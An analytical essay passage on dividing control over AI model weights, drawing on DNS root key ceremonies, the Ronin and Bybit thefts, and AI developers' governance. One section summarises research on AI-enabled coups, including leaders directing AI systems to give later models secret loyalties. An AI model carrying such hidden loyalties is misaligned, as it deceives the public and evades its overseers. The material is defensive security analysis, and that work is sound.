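Vault customers can also choose between splitting the unseal key and having an HSM or a cloud provider's key service unseal each server automatically. With automatic unsealing, key holders get shares of a "recovery key", which is still needed to create a new root token but not to restart a server. A customer can switch back to split keys only while the provider's service is running.

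Using two providers doesn't necessarily make theft harder. A test feature in Vault 1.15 could protect the same data with two or three providers, so that the server could still start if one was unavailable. Since any one of them was enough to unlock the data, each additional provider gave an attacker another way in. To make theft harder, the developer would need a design that requires both providers, and an outage at either one would then stop the server from starting.

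Some providers rent out a whole HSM and let the customer control its users and keys. The provider's staff can still switch it off or damage it, and may have some role in updating it. Thales lets a service provider load a firmware package onto a Luna appliance without the HSM security officer's login, but its standard instructions require that login to install the package on the HSM itself. A developer that rents an HSM should therefore keep the security officer's login and require a quorum to use it.

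Where the model runs matters as much as who owns the HSM. If the developer's own HSM sends file keys to rented servers, the provider's staff may still be able to read the weights in memory, so moving the key in-house mainly protects the stored copies. Moving the key helps most with an archived model that the developer never decrypts on rented machines, because the provider then has only an encrypted file, and the developer can require three of its own custodians to decrypt it.

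## Key ceremonies and multi-party schemes in practice

A developer that requires three custodians to decrypt an archived model is relying on an arrangement that other organizations have used for years. AI developers have published very little about how their own schemes work, so most of the evidence comes from elsewhere. One scheme has protected the internet's naming system since 2010 with no known theft of its key. Two others, at cryptocurrency companies, failed, with combined losses of about $2 billion. To judge any such scheme, it helps to know who could act, who could block an action and who could change the membership.

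### The DNS root key

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. At the top is the root zone, which lists the servers responsible for each ending, such as .com. The root zone has been digitally signed since 2010, so a resolver (a computer that looks up names for users) can detect a forged entry.

Two organizations sign the DNS root zone, each with its own key, as Verisign's Duane Wessels explains in CircleID's *Verisign’s Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, operates the key-signing key, usually called the root key, which signs only other keys. Verisign, a US company, operates the zone-signing key, which signs everything else in the root zone. Verisign replaces its key every three months, and ICANN has to sign each replacement with the root key.

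ICANN does this about four times a year at a key ceremony, a scripted, witnessed and recorded session. The ceremonies alternate between two secure sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. ICANN's affiliate PTI does the work, under policies published by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root zone.

Twenty-one volunteers from the technical community also take part. Each site has seven "crypto officers", and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of them to activate an HSM that holds the root key. Seven more volunteers, the recovery shareholders, serve both sites. Each keeps one share of the key that encrypts the backups, and rebuilding that key takes five shares. None of the volunteers may be affiliated with ICANN, PTI or Verisign.

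An officer doesn't take a card home. The cards stay in safe deposit boxes inside ICANN's safe, and each officer holds a metal key to one box. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) divides the other keys and codes as follows:

| Item | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Codes for the door system | System administrators |
| Combination of the safe that contains the HSMs | Two safe controllers |
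| Combination of the safe that contains the officers' boxes | Two different safe controllers |
| Guard key, needed to open any officer's box | Ceremony administrator |
| Key to one officer's box | That officer |
| One share of the backup key | A recovery shareholder |

ICANN's volunteers hold only small keys and shares of the key that decrypts the backups. Three officers acting alone could not get into the building with their small keys. Five shareholders could rebuild the decryption key, but the backups are in ICANN's safes.

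### A ceremony step by step

A normal signing ceremony goes roughly like this:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends ICANN a file of the public keys it needs signed for the next quarter. ICANN's operations team writes a detailed script.
2. Staff escort the officers and witnesses into the ceremony room. No authorized person may be there alone.
3. In a locked cage beside the room, one safe controller opens the safe with the HSMs and another opens the safe with the boxes. The ceremony administrator and each officer use their two keys together to open that officer's box.
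4. The equipment and cards come out in tamper-evident bags. The participants check each bag for damage and compare its serial number with the one in the records.
5. The administrator starts a laptop from a disc that nobody can write to and connects an HSM. Three officers' cards activate it.
6. The laptop reads Verisign's file and displays its fingerprint as a list of unusual words. A Verisign representative, after proving their identity and employment, reads out the list from Verisign's own copy. If the words match, the administrator tells the program to sign.
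7. Staff save the signatures on a USB drive and later send them to Verisign, which checks them before using them. The participants seal everything in bags again and return it to the safes.

According to the 2022 procedure, this takes at least nine people: three officers, the ceremony administrator, two internal witnesses, two safe controllers and a system administrator.

APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), written by one of the volunteers, describes their role as observer and keyholder. ICANN's staff carry out the signing, and the volunteers do not handle the root key.

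IANA broadcasts each ceremony live and then publishes the camera footage, annotated script and logs. It also publishes the laptop's operating system, so outsiders can examine the software that displayed the words and made the signatures. This matters because an officer in the room can't tell whether the laptop is signing what it displays.

Outside auditors review the scheme every year. IANA (2026) announced the sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key without exceptions, covering the period to November 30, 2025. A ceremony can deviate from its script and still satisfy an auditor, because the staff document such departures and handle them as incidents. An officer who described the April 2025 ceremony for LACNIC (2025), the Latin American internet registry, wrote that it was the first in two years with no exceptions to the script.

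### The 2026 ceremonies and the new root key

ICANN held three ceremonies between February and August 2026 while preparing to replace the root key. On February 11, staff in El Segundo introduced a backup HSM, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026). The April 30 ceremony in Culpeper included the destruction of two old HSMs. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* (2026) includes certificates for both devices and footage of maintenance on the two safes the day before the ceremony. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) documents the destruction of two more HSMs in El Segundo on August 12.

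Destroying an old HSM removes one place from which someone might extract a key. Otherwise, the organization would have to guard the retired device for as long as it held a key worth stealing.

The HSM manufacturer also influenced the timing of the key change. Wessels and Arends (2026) recount that ICANN generated a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because the HSMs had reached the end of support. ICANN switched to another manufacturer and generated a different key in 2024.

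Replacing the root key is harder than replacing Verisign's, because every resolver that checks signatures needs the new key. Most add it automatically after it has been published for 30 days, signed by a key they already trust. ICANN planned the first replacement for October 2017 but postponed it by a year because the data about resolvers' readiness looked contradictory. For the second replacement, ICANN first published the new key in January 2025. About 500 days later, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it.

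In August 2026 the ceremony produced four sets of signatures. One moved the root zone to the new key, and the others allowed ICANN and Verisign to delay the change or reverse it. This was sensible preparation, but it meant the officers had approved several outcomes in advance and left others to choose among them.

ICANN switched to its new key-signing key (KSK) at 14:00 UTC on October 11, 2026. Four days later it announced that it had completed the change as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) from JPRS, the Japanese registry. ICANN had also received reports of problems on some systems and was assessing whether they were related. It plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027, and can reverse the change until then.

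### How much the volunteers can block

A ceremony needs only three of a site's seven officers, so at least five must refuse to stop it. Stopping ceremonies at both sites would take ten of the fourteen. Nothing would happen at first, because Verisign would already have signatures for the rest of the quarter. When those ran out, resolvers that check signatures would start rejecting answers, and many users would be unable to reach websites or send email. The refusal would therefore mostly harm the public, whom the officers represent.

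If officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows ICANN staff to film themselves, drill open the boxes and sign. All the cards that need a PIN use the same one, which IANA publishes in its policy, so the officers don't know any secret that the staff don't.

The procedure is meant for emergencies such as a travel ban, and the root zone needs such a procedure. In 2021, volunteers had to attend remotely because of the pandemic. But the procedure does not distinguish between officers who are unable to come and those who refuse, so ICANN could presumably treat officers who refused on principle as unavailable.

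Even the staff have sometimes been locked out. In February 2020, a safe in El Segundo would not open during maintenance on the day before a ceremony. ICANN postponed the ceremony for a few days while a locksmith drilled into the safe. The delay did no harm because the existing signatures were valid for several more weeks. (The volunteer's account for APNIC mentions a failed safe lock that once caused a two-day delay but gives no date, so it may refer to another incident.)

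If ICANN couldn't use either site, it could create a temporary root key on another HSM without using any cards or boxes. Resolvers would not trust the new key until their operators installed it, so thousands of independent operators can block a new key more effectively than the volunteers can block use of the existing one.

The volunteers are much better at exposing misuse than at preventing it. A volunteer would notice a drilled lock or a bag with the wrong serial number, and could report it publicly. The volunteers have no contractual duty to ICANN, so it can't easily order them to keep quiet. The risk of exposure may well deter ICANN's staff, because the scheme exists to persuade the public that the root key is safe.

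### Who can change the root key's rules

ICANN runs the process that selects the volunteers, and its operations team maintains the lists of officers and key-share holders. The same team writes the ceremony scripts, conducts internal audits and helps the outside auditors. These are reasonable jobs for a security team, but they give ICANN's team influence over nearly every check on the scheme.

A committee approves changes to the policies. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Policy Management Authority Charter* (2025) gives it eight voting members, namely a chair, the head of PTI and the heads of six ICANN departments. A change needs 75% of the votes, so six members can approve one, but a single objection forces further discussion first. The committee manages its own membership. Neither Verisign nor the volunteers have a seat.

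The committee could remove the three-officer rule from the written policy with six votes, but a hardware security module (HSM) would still require three officers' cards. Staff would have to get the cards and set up a device with a new rule, though the committee could make this easier by widening the emergency procedure.

Before the root zone was signed, the US government considered a scheme that would have divided this power between organizations. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, archived in 2008, would have given each of several separate "root key operators" a share of the root key, so no single organization would have run every site and kept every list. The scheme would probably have been slower and more expensive, since each operator would have needed its own secure facilities and staff.

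The volunteer who wrote for APNIC worries that the US government could prevent foreign volunteers from attending, because both key ceremony sites are in the United States. A third site abroad, perhaps near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore, would make that harder.

### Who administers the doors

ICANN divides the administration of its door system among several people. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Access Control Procedure* (2025), only a system administrator can program the system, but its controls are in the cage with the safes. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness must escort the system administrator there, and neither escort may hold the codes. A manager approves each new user in advance and later compares the list of users with a separate record.

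No one can therefore both change the rule and reach the controls alone. The weakest part is probably the comparison afterwards, because the system administrator produces the list that the manager checks. A dishonest administrator might be able to leave a name off, unless the escorts read the list too.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Physical Security Policy* (2025) also requires an outside monitoring company to treat any loss of communication with the site as an intrusion, which makes the alarm hard to disable unnoticed. The company must respond the same way if anyone enters without the manager announcing it beforehand. At Anthropic, by contrast, the setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the logging, and nobody noticed the missing logs for eleven months.

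All these measures depend on staff in different roles not conspiring. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025) says that careless vetting and supervision would jeopardize multi-person control. The published roles suggest that about five people could sign without any volunteer: a ceremony administrator, an internal witness, one controller for each safe, and the manager who announces entries. They would also have to break into the officers' boxes and explain the damage. The true minimum could be lower if any role's limits don't work as written.

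Forging an entry in the root zone may be even easier, because it doesn't require the root key. Someone who can use Verisign's zone-signing key can sign a false entry on any day of the quarter, and resolvers will accept the signature. Verisign presumably protects this key well, but that protection depends on its own staff and procedures, not on the fourteen officers or the cameras in El Segundo.

### Ronin: five keys, one company

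The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its online game *Axie Infinity*. Players moved money between Ronin and the larger Ethereum network through a "bridge", which held the deposits. Nine validators, each with its own key, controlled the bridge, and a withdrawal needed five of their signatures.

Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators. In November 2021, when the game's traffic was straining its systems, the Axie DAO, a separate body that ran a fifth validator, gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022, thieves broke into Sky Mavis's systems, signed with its four keys and used the old permission to get the fifth signature. They took roughly $600 million. The company noticed six days later, after a user couldn't make a withdrawal.

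The stated quorum was five of nine, but an intruder who controlled one company's systems could meet it. Counting the organizations that control the keys helps show how many separate parties are needed to reach the quorum. Sky Mavis had four keys, so it needed only one partner, and the old permission removed even that need. It couldn't block a withdrawal by itself, though, because the other five validators could supply five signatures.

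After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight. If it still ran four validators and a different organization ran each of the others, a withdrawal would require at least five organizations. If it also still held the old permission, four would be enough, so each forgotten permission reduces the benefit of a higher threshold.

The threshold itself depended on software that somebody had to maintain. In August 2024, a faulty upgrade to the bridge caused it to misread the number of approvals a withdrawal required. Benign hackers withdrew about $12 million without needing any validator's key, and returned the money.

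### Bybit: three signers, one screen

The cryptocurrency exchange Bybit kept much of its customers' ether in a wallet that needed signatures from three authorized people. The signers used a website run by another company, Safe, to see each proposed transaction, then signed it with their own devices.

In February 2025, intruders took over the computer of a developer at Safe and used the developer's access to change the website's code to target Bybit. On February 21, Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer to another of the company's wallets. The transaction they signed instead replaced the program that controlled the wallet and enforced the three-signature rule. The thieves could then empty the wallet without any more signatures, and they took about $1.5 billion. The FBI attributed both this theft and the one at Ronin to North Korea.

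All three signers relied on the same website, so one person who could change it could deceive them all without a knowing accomplice. Nobody stole their keys or forged a signature. The signers were authorized, and the wallet worked as designed.

More signers would have helped only if some of them had checked the transaction by some means other than the false website. Suppose each signer has a 10% chance of making an independent check that would reveal the fraud. The chance that at least one signer finds it is about 27% with three signers and about 65% with ten.

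The root key ceremony has a better check at this point, because Verisign's representative reads out the fingerprint from Verisign's copy of the file. An intruder who altered the file on its way to ICANN would also have to alter Verisign's copy or deceive its representative. But the participants still rely on the same laptop screen. If somebody tampered with the laptop's software before the ceremony, it could display the right words and sign something else. Publishing the software and checking the resulting signatures makes such tampering easier to discover, but the officers still can't see it as it happens.

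In the theft from Bybit, the same quorum of signers could also approve both routine transfers to another wallet and the replacement of the program that counts signatures. Replacing that program changes the rule for every later transaction, but the website made the replacement look like a routine transfer.

### Stated and actual quorums

The table compares the three schemes. The figure for the root key is an estimate based on published roles, and the figures for Ronin and Bybit come from what the thieves managed to do.

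| Scheme | Stated quorum | Smallest sufficient group | Who could change the membership or rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS root key | 3 of 7 officers at a site | About five people in roles that ICANN fills | ICANN's operations team keeps the lists, and six committee votes can change the policy |
| Ronin in 2022 | 5 of 9 validators | One person controlling Sky Mavis's systems | A validator could lend its signature to another |
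| Bybit in 2025 | Three signers | One person able to alter the signing website | The three signers, who did so without realizing |

The stated quorums made the Ronin and Bybit schemes look stronger than they were. For the root key, "three of seven" understates how many people are needed to sign but overstates the volunteers' power. The three volunteers need ICANN to sign, and in an emergency ICANN could sign without them.

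The root key's good record is also weaker evidence because stealing the key would be only an attacker's first step. The attacker would still have to get false answers to users without anyone noticing. Bybit's thieves, by contrast, had $1.5 billion in ether as soon as they succeeded. Model weights are more like the ether, since a thief can use a copy immediately. Stolen weights are also harder to contain, because nobody can freeze a copied file the way exchanges can sometimes trace and freeze stolen cryptocurrency.

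### What carries over to an AI developer

The biggest difference between ICANN's key and a developer's model is how often people need to use them. ICANN scheduled four hours for the August 2026 ceremony, and the procedure requires at least nine people, so four ceremonies a year take about 144 person-hours. If a developer loaded a model ten times a day and held a ceremony each time, the ceremonies would take 360 person-hours a day, the full working day of 45 people. No company serving customers would accept that, and staff would soon get permission to skip steps.

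The weights of a model in service are more like Verisign's key, which is in constant use, than like the root key. The root zone's designers used the ceremony to decide which key could do the everyday signing, and for how long, instead of holding one for every change to a website's address. IANA's policy limits each root-key signature to 21 days, with nine overlapping signatures covering each quarter. A developer could hold a ceremony to approve the list of programs that may receive the weights' key for the next three months. This would protect the list from an administrator acting alone, but it wouldn't stop an engineer who could read the weights while an approved program was using them.

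Expiry helps less with weights than with signatures, because a false signature from the root key eventually stops working but a copied model doesn't.

An expiring list also lets its approvers stop the company's service by refusing to renew it, so the managers will want an emergency procedure much like ICANN's drill. If the old list instead stays valid until the approvers agree to a new one, they can refuse a suspicious change without shutting anything down, but a compromised program also stays on the list until they agree to remove it. A developer could avoid this by letting one person remove a program but requiring several to add one.

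The lesson from Bybit applies almost directly to an AI developer's access-control system. Approvers who click a button on an internal web page see whatever the people who maintain that page choose to show them. This risk may be acceptable for routine requests. For a change to the access policy, approvers could check the change's fingerprint on a device that the page's maintainers don't control, as ceremony participants do when Verisign's representative reads out the words. They would also need to understand the change, because a matching fingerprint shows only that nobody altered it.

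Ronin's problem is even more ordinary, because temporary permissions given during a busy month often outlast their purpose. A developer whose staff approve one another's requests could have many such permissions. A list of approvers won't show whether one of them has let a colleague or an automated account approve on their behalf, so the developer would have to look for these permissions separately and count everyone who can use them.

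An AI developer would find it harder to copy the openness of the root key ceremonies. ICANN can publish almost everything because its security depends on keeping a few keys secret, and the public can check the resulting signatures. A film of a developer's ceremony could reveal the layout of its secure rooms, the names of its custodians or details of an unreleased model. The developer could instead show the recordings to its board, a regulator or an outside auditor, but fewer people could then notice a problem.

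The developer could also appoint outsiders as custodians. On ICANN's terms, it would choose them, keep the list of their names, own the building and write the rule for acting without them. The custodians could still report a broken seal, but to prevent the developer from acting alone, they would need to hold something it could not get by drilling open a box, such as shares of a key that exists nowhere else. The developer would then risk losing the model if too many custodians lost their shares or refused to help.

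## How to divide administrative power inside an AI developer

A quorum of custodians is a weak check if one person can dismiss them and choose their successors. Administrators likewise answer to someone who can hire, direct and fire them. That person may have no privileged account and so would not appear in an audit of accounts.

### The power to hire and dismiss

Suppose one security chief manages everyone who runs the example developer's access-control system, but can't sign in to it. The chief can still tell an identity administrator to reset two staff accounts and hand over the new credentials. The administrator may see nothing odd about the request, because resets are routine. If the administrator refuses, the chief can appoint someone who will comply, or take the job and reset the accounts without anyone's help.

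The smallest sufficient group therefore has another upper limit, *m*, the number of people who must agree before someone new can fill these posts. The group is no larger than the smallest of *m*, *k* (the number needed to use the rule) and *a* (the number needed to change it). If the chief can make appointments alone, *m* = 1, and one person is enough however large *k* and *a* are.

A formal right to dismiss someone may also be hard to use. OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023. Four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied heavy pressure, he returned and most of the directors who had removed him were set to leave, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). An administrator who received conflicting orders from the two sides that week would have had to choose between them. A developer can settle this beforehand by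 building into the system whose approval each action requires. Otherwise, the outcome may depend on which side an engineer with root privileges prefers.

### Why controls should cover the chief executive

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a company's leaders are the insiders who most need to be subject to controls. The paper examines how a small group, or one person, could seize state power using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking.

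Davidson and colleagues point out that leaders have always needed help from people who can refuse or tell someone. In an AXRP interview, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson gives the example of US soldiers, who are strongly opposed to breaking the law. A leader who could replace such people with AI systems would no longer face that restraint. The head of an AI company could also tell its AI workforce to give the next models a secret loyalty, so that they serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors. Senior executives may already have the permissions this requires, or be able to demand them, so Davidson and colleagues conclude that security must be "robust to even the most senior insiders".

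"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, says such a coup would take AI far more capable than the models of the time. But a developer doesn't have to expect a coup to accept the paper's conclusion that nobody, including the chief executive, should have unchecked access. Someone could steal the chief executive's credentials or blackmail the executive, and could do more damage if nobody were able to refuse the executive's requests.

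The argument also shows a weakness in Anthropic's reasons for leaving sophisticated insiders out of its ASL-3 commitment in 2025. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, so the few employees able to steal one added little to the risk. That is reasonable when the threat is amateurs trying to make weapons, but not when it is a coup, because one insider with the right model may be enough.

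Anthropic's current recommendations for the whole industry are closer to Davidson and colleagues' view. Once AI can automate AI research, Anthropic thinks developers will probably need to restrict insiders "up to and including the company's CEO" and the most privileged technical staff. However, it says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. Its own plans for that stage include monitoring insiders but no comparable restriction on the CEO.

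Davidson and colleagues make several proposals for access:

- Different teams should control different stages of development, such as writing the description of how a model should behave, turning it into training data, and training the model. People should still head separate stages after AI can do all the work.
- Using a model without safeguards should require several people's permission, or happen only through an interface that logs every use. Better still, the developer could avoid making such models, or make one for a particular test and then delete it.
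- Several people should review all the code used to develop a model, although two of them could conspire.
- The developer should take a fingerprint of the weights immediately after training, store it in several safe places, and regularly check that the weights still match.

The fingerprint takes little compute and would reveal any later change to the weights, unless the person who made the change could also alter every stored copy of the fingerprint. It wouldn't reveal a secret loyalty that someone added during training. It also wouldn't reveal theft, because copying a file doesn't change it. Legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights too, so somebody has to approve each new fingerprint, and that person becomes another administrator to control. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning needs more research, because technical staff do it often and any such process could remove a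 model's safeguards.

They also concede that a powerful leader could remove many of these measures, but they still expect the measures to help, partly because other people could resist their removal. A government would have to agree to changes in its contract with the company, for example, and employees would object to losing their say. A leader also has less excuse to remove a control that barely slows researchers down. And many leaders might only think of seizing power if they had an easy opportunity.

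That last point seems the most persuasive for access control, since it doesn't require anyone to stop a determined leader. Their hope that leaders will support strict controls now, before anyone knows who will be able to seize power, is less convincing, because a chief executive whose company is well ahead may already have a good idea who it will be. The other arguments depend on people noticing when a leader removes a control, and the developer can arrange for them to notice.

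### Repairing the example developer

Any one of fourteen people can currently take the example developer's weights without help. Suppose the company assigns identity, machines, code and keys to four separate teams, with nobody on more than one. Suppose it also appoints seven custodians from outside those teams and requires three of them to sign any change to the rules.

| Route | People needed before | Repair | People needed after |
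|---|---|---|---|
| Request and approval | 2 | A readable copy needs two approvers, one from another team | 3 |
| Ordinary change to the approval software | 2 | Three custodians sign each new version | 3 |
| Control of staff accounts | 1 | Staff sign requests and approvals with keys that identity administrators can't replace | 3 |
| Root privileges on the weight servers | 1 | The model runs in an enclave that nobody can log in to | 3 |
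| Emergency change to the approval software | 1 | Engineers can only stop the service or restore an approved version | Closed |
| Cloud root account | 1 | The account holds only encrypted files, and the key service is elsewhere | 3 |

The first row matters because two staff members could always have cooperated through the normal procedure. Most staff don't need a readable copy of the model file and can use the model through an interface that never gives them the file.

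In the other rows marked 3, an attacker would have to get three custodians to sign something they shouldn't. An identity administrator can still take over accounts, but can't produce valid signatures for them without changing the list of signing keys. An engineer with root privileges can switch off a weight server, but would need a new approved program to read the weights. Two engineers can still write that program and add it to the shared code, but the key service won't release the key to it until the custodians sign. The holder of the cloud root account could delete the encrypted files, so using that account should also require two people.

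The custodians' own rules need the same protection. Three custodians should have to sign before anyone can add a custodian, lower the threshold, replace a signing key or change what the logs record. Managers can still dismiss a custodian from the company, which suspends that person's key immediately, but the seat stays empty until three of the remaining custodians approve a successor. This raises *m* from one to three. A chief who dismissed five custodians would leave too few to approve anything, which would stop the company from releasing weights but wouldn't give the chief a copy.

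Changes that loosen the rules should also wait, perhaps for 72 hours, while the system notifies every custodian, the heads of the four teams and a non-executive director. A leader who wanted to remove a control would then have to give a dozen people three days' notice, and any custodian could pause the change for a week. Changes that tighten the rules, such as removing an approver, take effect at once. A request to shorten the delay has to wait out the existing delay, because otherwise an attacker could shorten it first.

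Notice of a change is much less useful if the change can take effect immediately. For example, Anthropic promises to publish changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy on or before the day they take effect, so outsiders may have no time to object.

The developer should immediately copy each log entry to storage where nothing can be deleted for a fixed period. A separate team with no other administrative powers should run this storage, and an outside auditor could keep a daily cryptographic hash of the log to detect later deletions. An alarm should sound if entries stop arriving. In 2024, Anthropic planned to plant fake model weights to reveal unauthorized access. These could also catch a snooping administrator who didn't know which files were fake.

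The custodians could still conspire, or a false display could mislead them all into approving a malicious program, as happened at Bybit. An engineer with root privileges and a technician with physical access might together defeat the enclave's hardware, so the smallest sufficient group for a model in service may be only two. If the company rents the building, both could work for the cloud provider. The repair covers only finished models, so weights still in training need separate protection.

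AI agents could undo the separation between teams. If one manager can instruct the agents that do the work of all four teams, that manager may be able to act for every team without asking another person. Each team's agents should therefore take instructions only from that team, and an agent's signature should never count as a custodian's.

### Choosing the quorum

Suppose each of the seven custodians has a 2% chance of being compromised, whether by bribery, blackmail or a stolen device, and a 10% chance of being absent when the company needs a signature. Suppose also that these events are independent, so one custodian's compromise or absence doesn't make another's more likely. The 2% is only an illustration, since nobody has good data on it.

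There are 35 ways to choose three custodians from seven. The chance that exactly three are compromised is therefore 35 × 0.02³ × 0.98⁴, or about 0.0258%. Adding the chances of four, five, six and seven gives a 0.026% chance that at least three are compromised. The same method gives the chance that too few custodians are available.

| Quorum | Enough custodians compromised to act | Too few custodians available |
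|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 0.026% | 0.018% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.00053% | 0.27% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0000065% | 2.6% |

All three are far better than the original arrangement, in which fourteen people could act alone. If each of them also has a 2% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 25%.

Requiring five of seven signers instead of three makes a compromised quorum about 4,000 times less likely. But if the company needed a signature every day, it would fail to get a quorum about nine days a year, compared with about once in fifteen years when only three signers are required. The people waiting for those signatures would soon ask for a way to bypass the requirement.

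The improvement also does little good if there is an easier route. If one person can replace custodians alone and also has a 2% chance of being compromised, this adds about 2 percentage points of risk, about 76 times the risk from a 3-of-7 quorum. Requiring any two of four managers to agree on a replacement helps, but the risk is still about 0.23%, nearly nine times that of the quorum. A developer should therefore fix its appointment procedure before raising the threshold.

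The most doubtful assumption is that custodians fail independently. Custodians with the same employer can all receive the same order and fear for their jobs. If their laptops share a company network, an intruder who takes it over may be able to reach them all. If they use the same model of signing device, a single flaw or malicious update could affect every device. Even a 0.1% chance of such a shared failure adds almost four times the original risk of a 3-of-7 quorum, and raising the threshold to five doesn't reduce that added risk.

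Custodians can also influence one another. In the interview, Davidson describes a tactic from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, in which a plotter gathers the senior generals and announces that they have all agreed to a coup, and nobody objects. An executive could tell each custodian that the others have already signed. The approval system should therefore collect signatures separately and hide them until everyone has answered or the deadline passes.

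### Who could serve from outside

If all seven custodians are employees, the company's managers have some influence over every signature. If instead four are employees and three are outsiders, and the three required signatures must include at least one outsider's, the chance of a compromised quorum falls only slightly on the same assumptions, to 0.023%, and the chance of having no valid quorum rises to about 0.11%. The main benefit is that the four employees can no longer approve a change on their own just because their chief executive orders them to.

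Outsiders need to understand what they are signing, be reachable at night, and be able to refuse without losing their position. Few candidates meet all three conditions.

Board members have legal authority over the chief executive, so they are a natural choice for approving appointments. They are less suited to approving programs, because they would have to rely on advice from the staff they are supposed to check. The chief executive may also sit on the board. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its chief executive could break tied board votes, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

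An outside auditor is more likely to have the technical skill, but the developer usually pays the auditor. Anthropic has sensible rules for the outsiders who review its risk reports, and they would suit custodians too. The reviewing organization can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, its reviewers can't have close personal relationships with anyone there, and the organization's success shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. Anthropic gives these reviewers 30 days to comment, but a custodian may have to decide within hours.

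A cloud provider has the staff to respond at any hour, but it makes a poor custodian for weights on its own machines because its employees already control the layers beneath the developer's software. Some providers also develop competing models. A cloud provider would be a better custodian for an archived model that the developer stores elsewhere.

A government could be a custodian, and it would be the hardest one for a company to pressure. Davidson and colleagues favor contracts that let both the company and the government veto particularly dangerous projects. They also count heads of state among the people most likely to attempt a coup, so a scheme that let one official act alone would alarm them.

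### What Anthropic's trust can stop

Anthropic already has an outside body with unusual powers, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed before its shares went on sale, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors but cannot vote on other stockholder matters. The seven founders together control 50.1% of the votes on those matters.

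The Trust's control of the board has limits. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), relaying TechCrunch, reports that a board committee can reject the Trust's choice for one of its four directors and let employees vote instead. The committee can do the same if the Trust decides to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Before the filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the Trust could also block major decisions under terms the company hadn't disclosed.

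The Trust's powers over risk are mostly rights to review. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs its approval to choose the reviewers. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, normally decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead with a model. They tell the board and the Trust afterwards. The board has to approve changes to the policy, but only has to consult the Trust about them.

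The one exception is that both the board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other companies' models. Each therefore has a veto, but it works through the company's rules. If a chief executive ignored it, the trustees could protest publicly or replace directors, and the new directors could dismiss the executive. The model could be running while they did this.

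A technical veto would prevent the model from running, because the key service would not release the key without a trustee's signature. The policy's governance rules don't give the trustees a signing key. They would also be an odd choice for approving software every week, since the current members are the head of a health charity, the head of a think tank, a former Federal Reserve chair and a physicist. They would be much better suited to approving new custodians and changes to the threshold. These decisions are rare, depend more on judging people than on judging code, and determine *m*.

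Even trustees may not be fully independent. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, had joined the Trust. In August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026). There is no sign that this affected his work as a trustee. But someone who hopes for a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers. A developer could therefore bar outside custodians from working for it until, say, two years after they step down.

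Anthropic's staff also have a right to information. Under the July 2026 version of the policy, at least 200 employees receive each risk report without redactions, and all staff with ordinary clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. Previously, everyone with ordinary clearance was supposed to get the full report. A group of 200 is hard to silence, and Anthropic expects these employees to speak up if the public version leaves out too much. Like the volunteers at the DNS root ceremonies, they can expose a bad decision more easily than they can block it.

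Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer to go to at least one board member. It has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who sits on the board, though Anthropic's separate reporting policy may cover those complaints.

### Objections to dividing power

Engineers may reasonably worry about emergencies. Under the repaired rules, one engineer can stop a server or close an account alone, so nobody has to wake three custodians if an intruder is copying the weights at 3 a.m. The delay applies only to changes that give someone more access. A few emergencies will require such changes, for example when a flaw makes every approved program unusable. The custodians can prepare for some of these by approving a basic recovery program in advance. In the others, the service may be down for hours or days, which could cost a large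 developer a great deal of money. A malicious engineer could cause the same damage by stopping servers.

Dividing power also creates more keys to lose. A 3-of-7 quorum still works after the company loses four keys, but not after it loses a fifth. Custodians should sign a test message every month so that the company can find and replace failed keys before then. The company should also keep a second encrypted copy of the weights under a different key, with a quorum at least as strict. Permanently giving up the power to change the rules, as Apple did, would be unwise for the only copy of a model.

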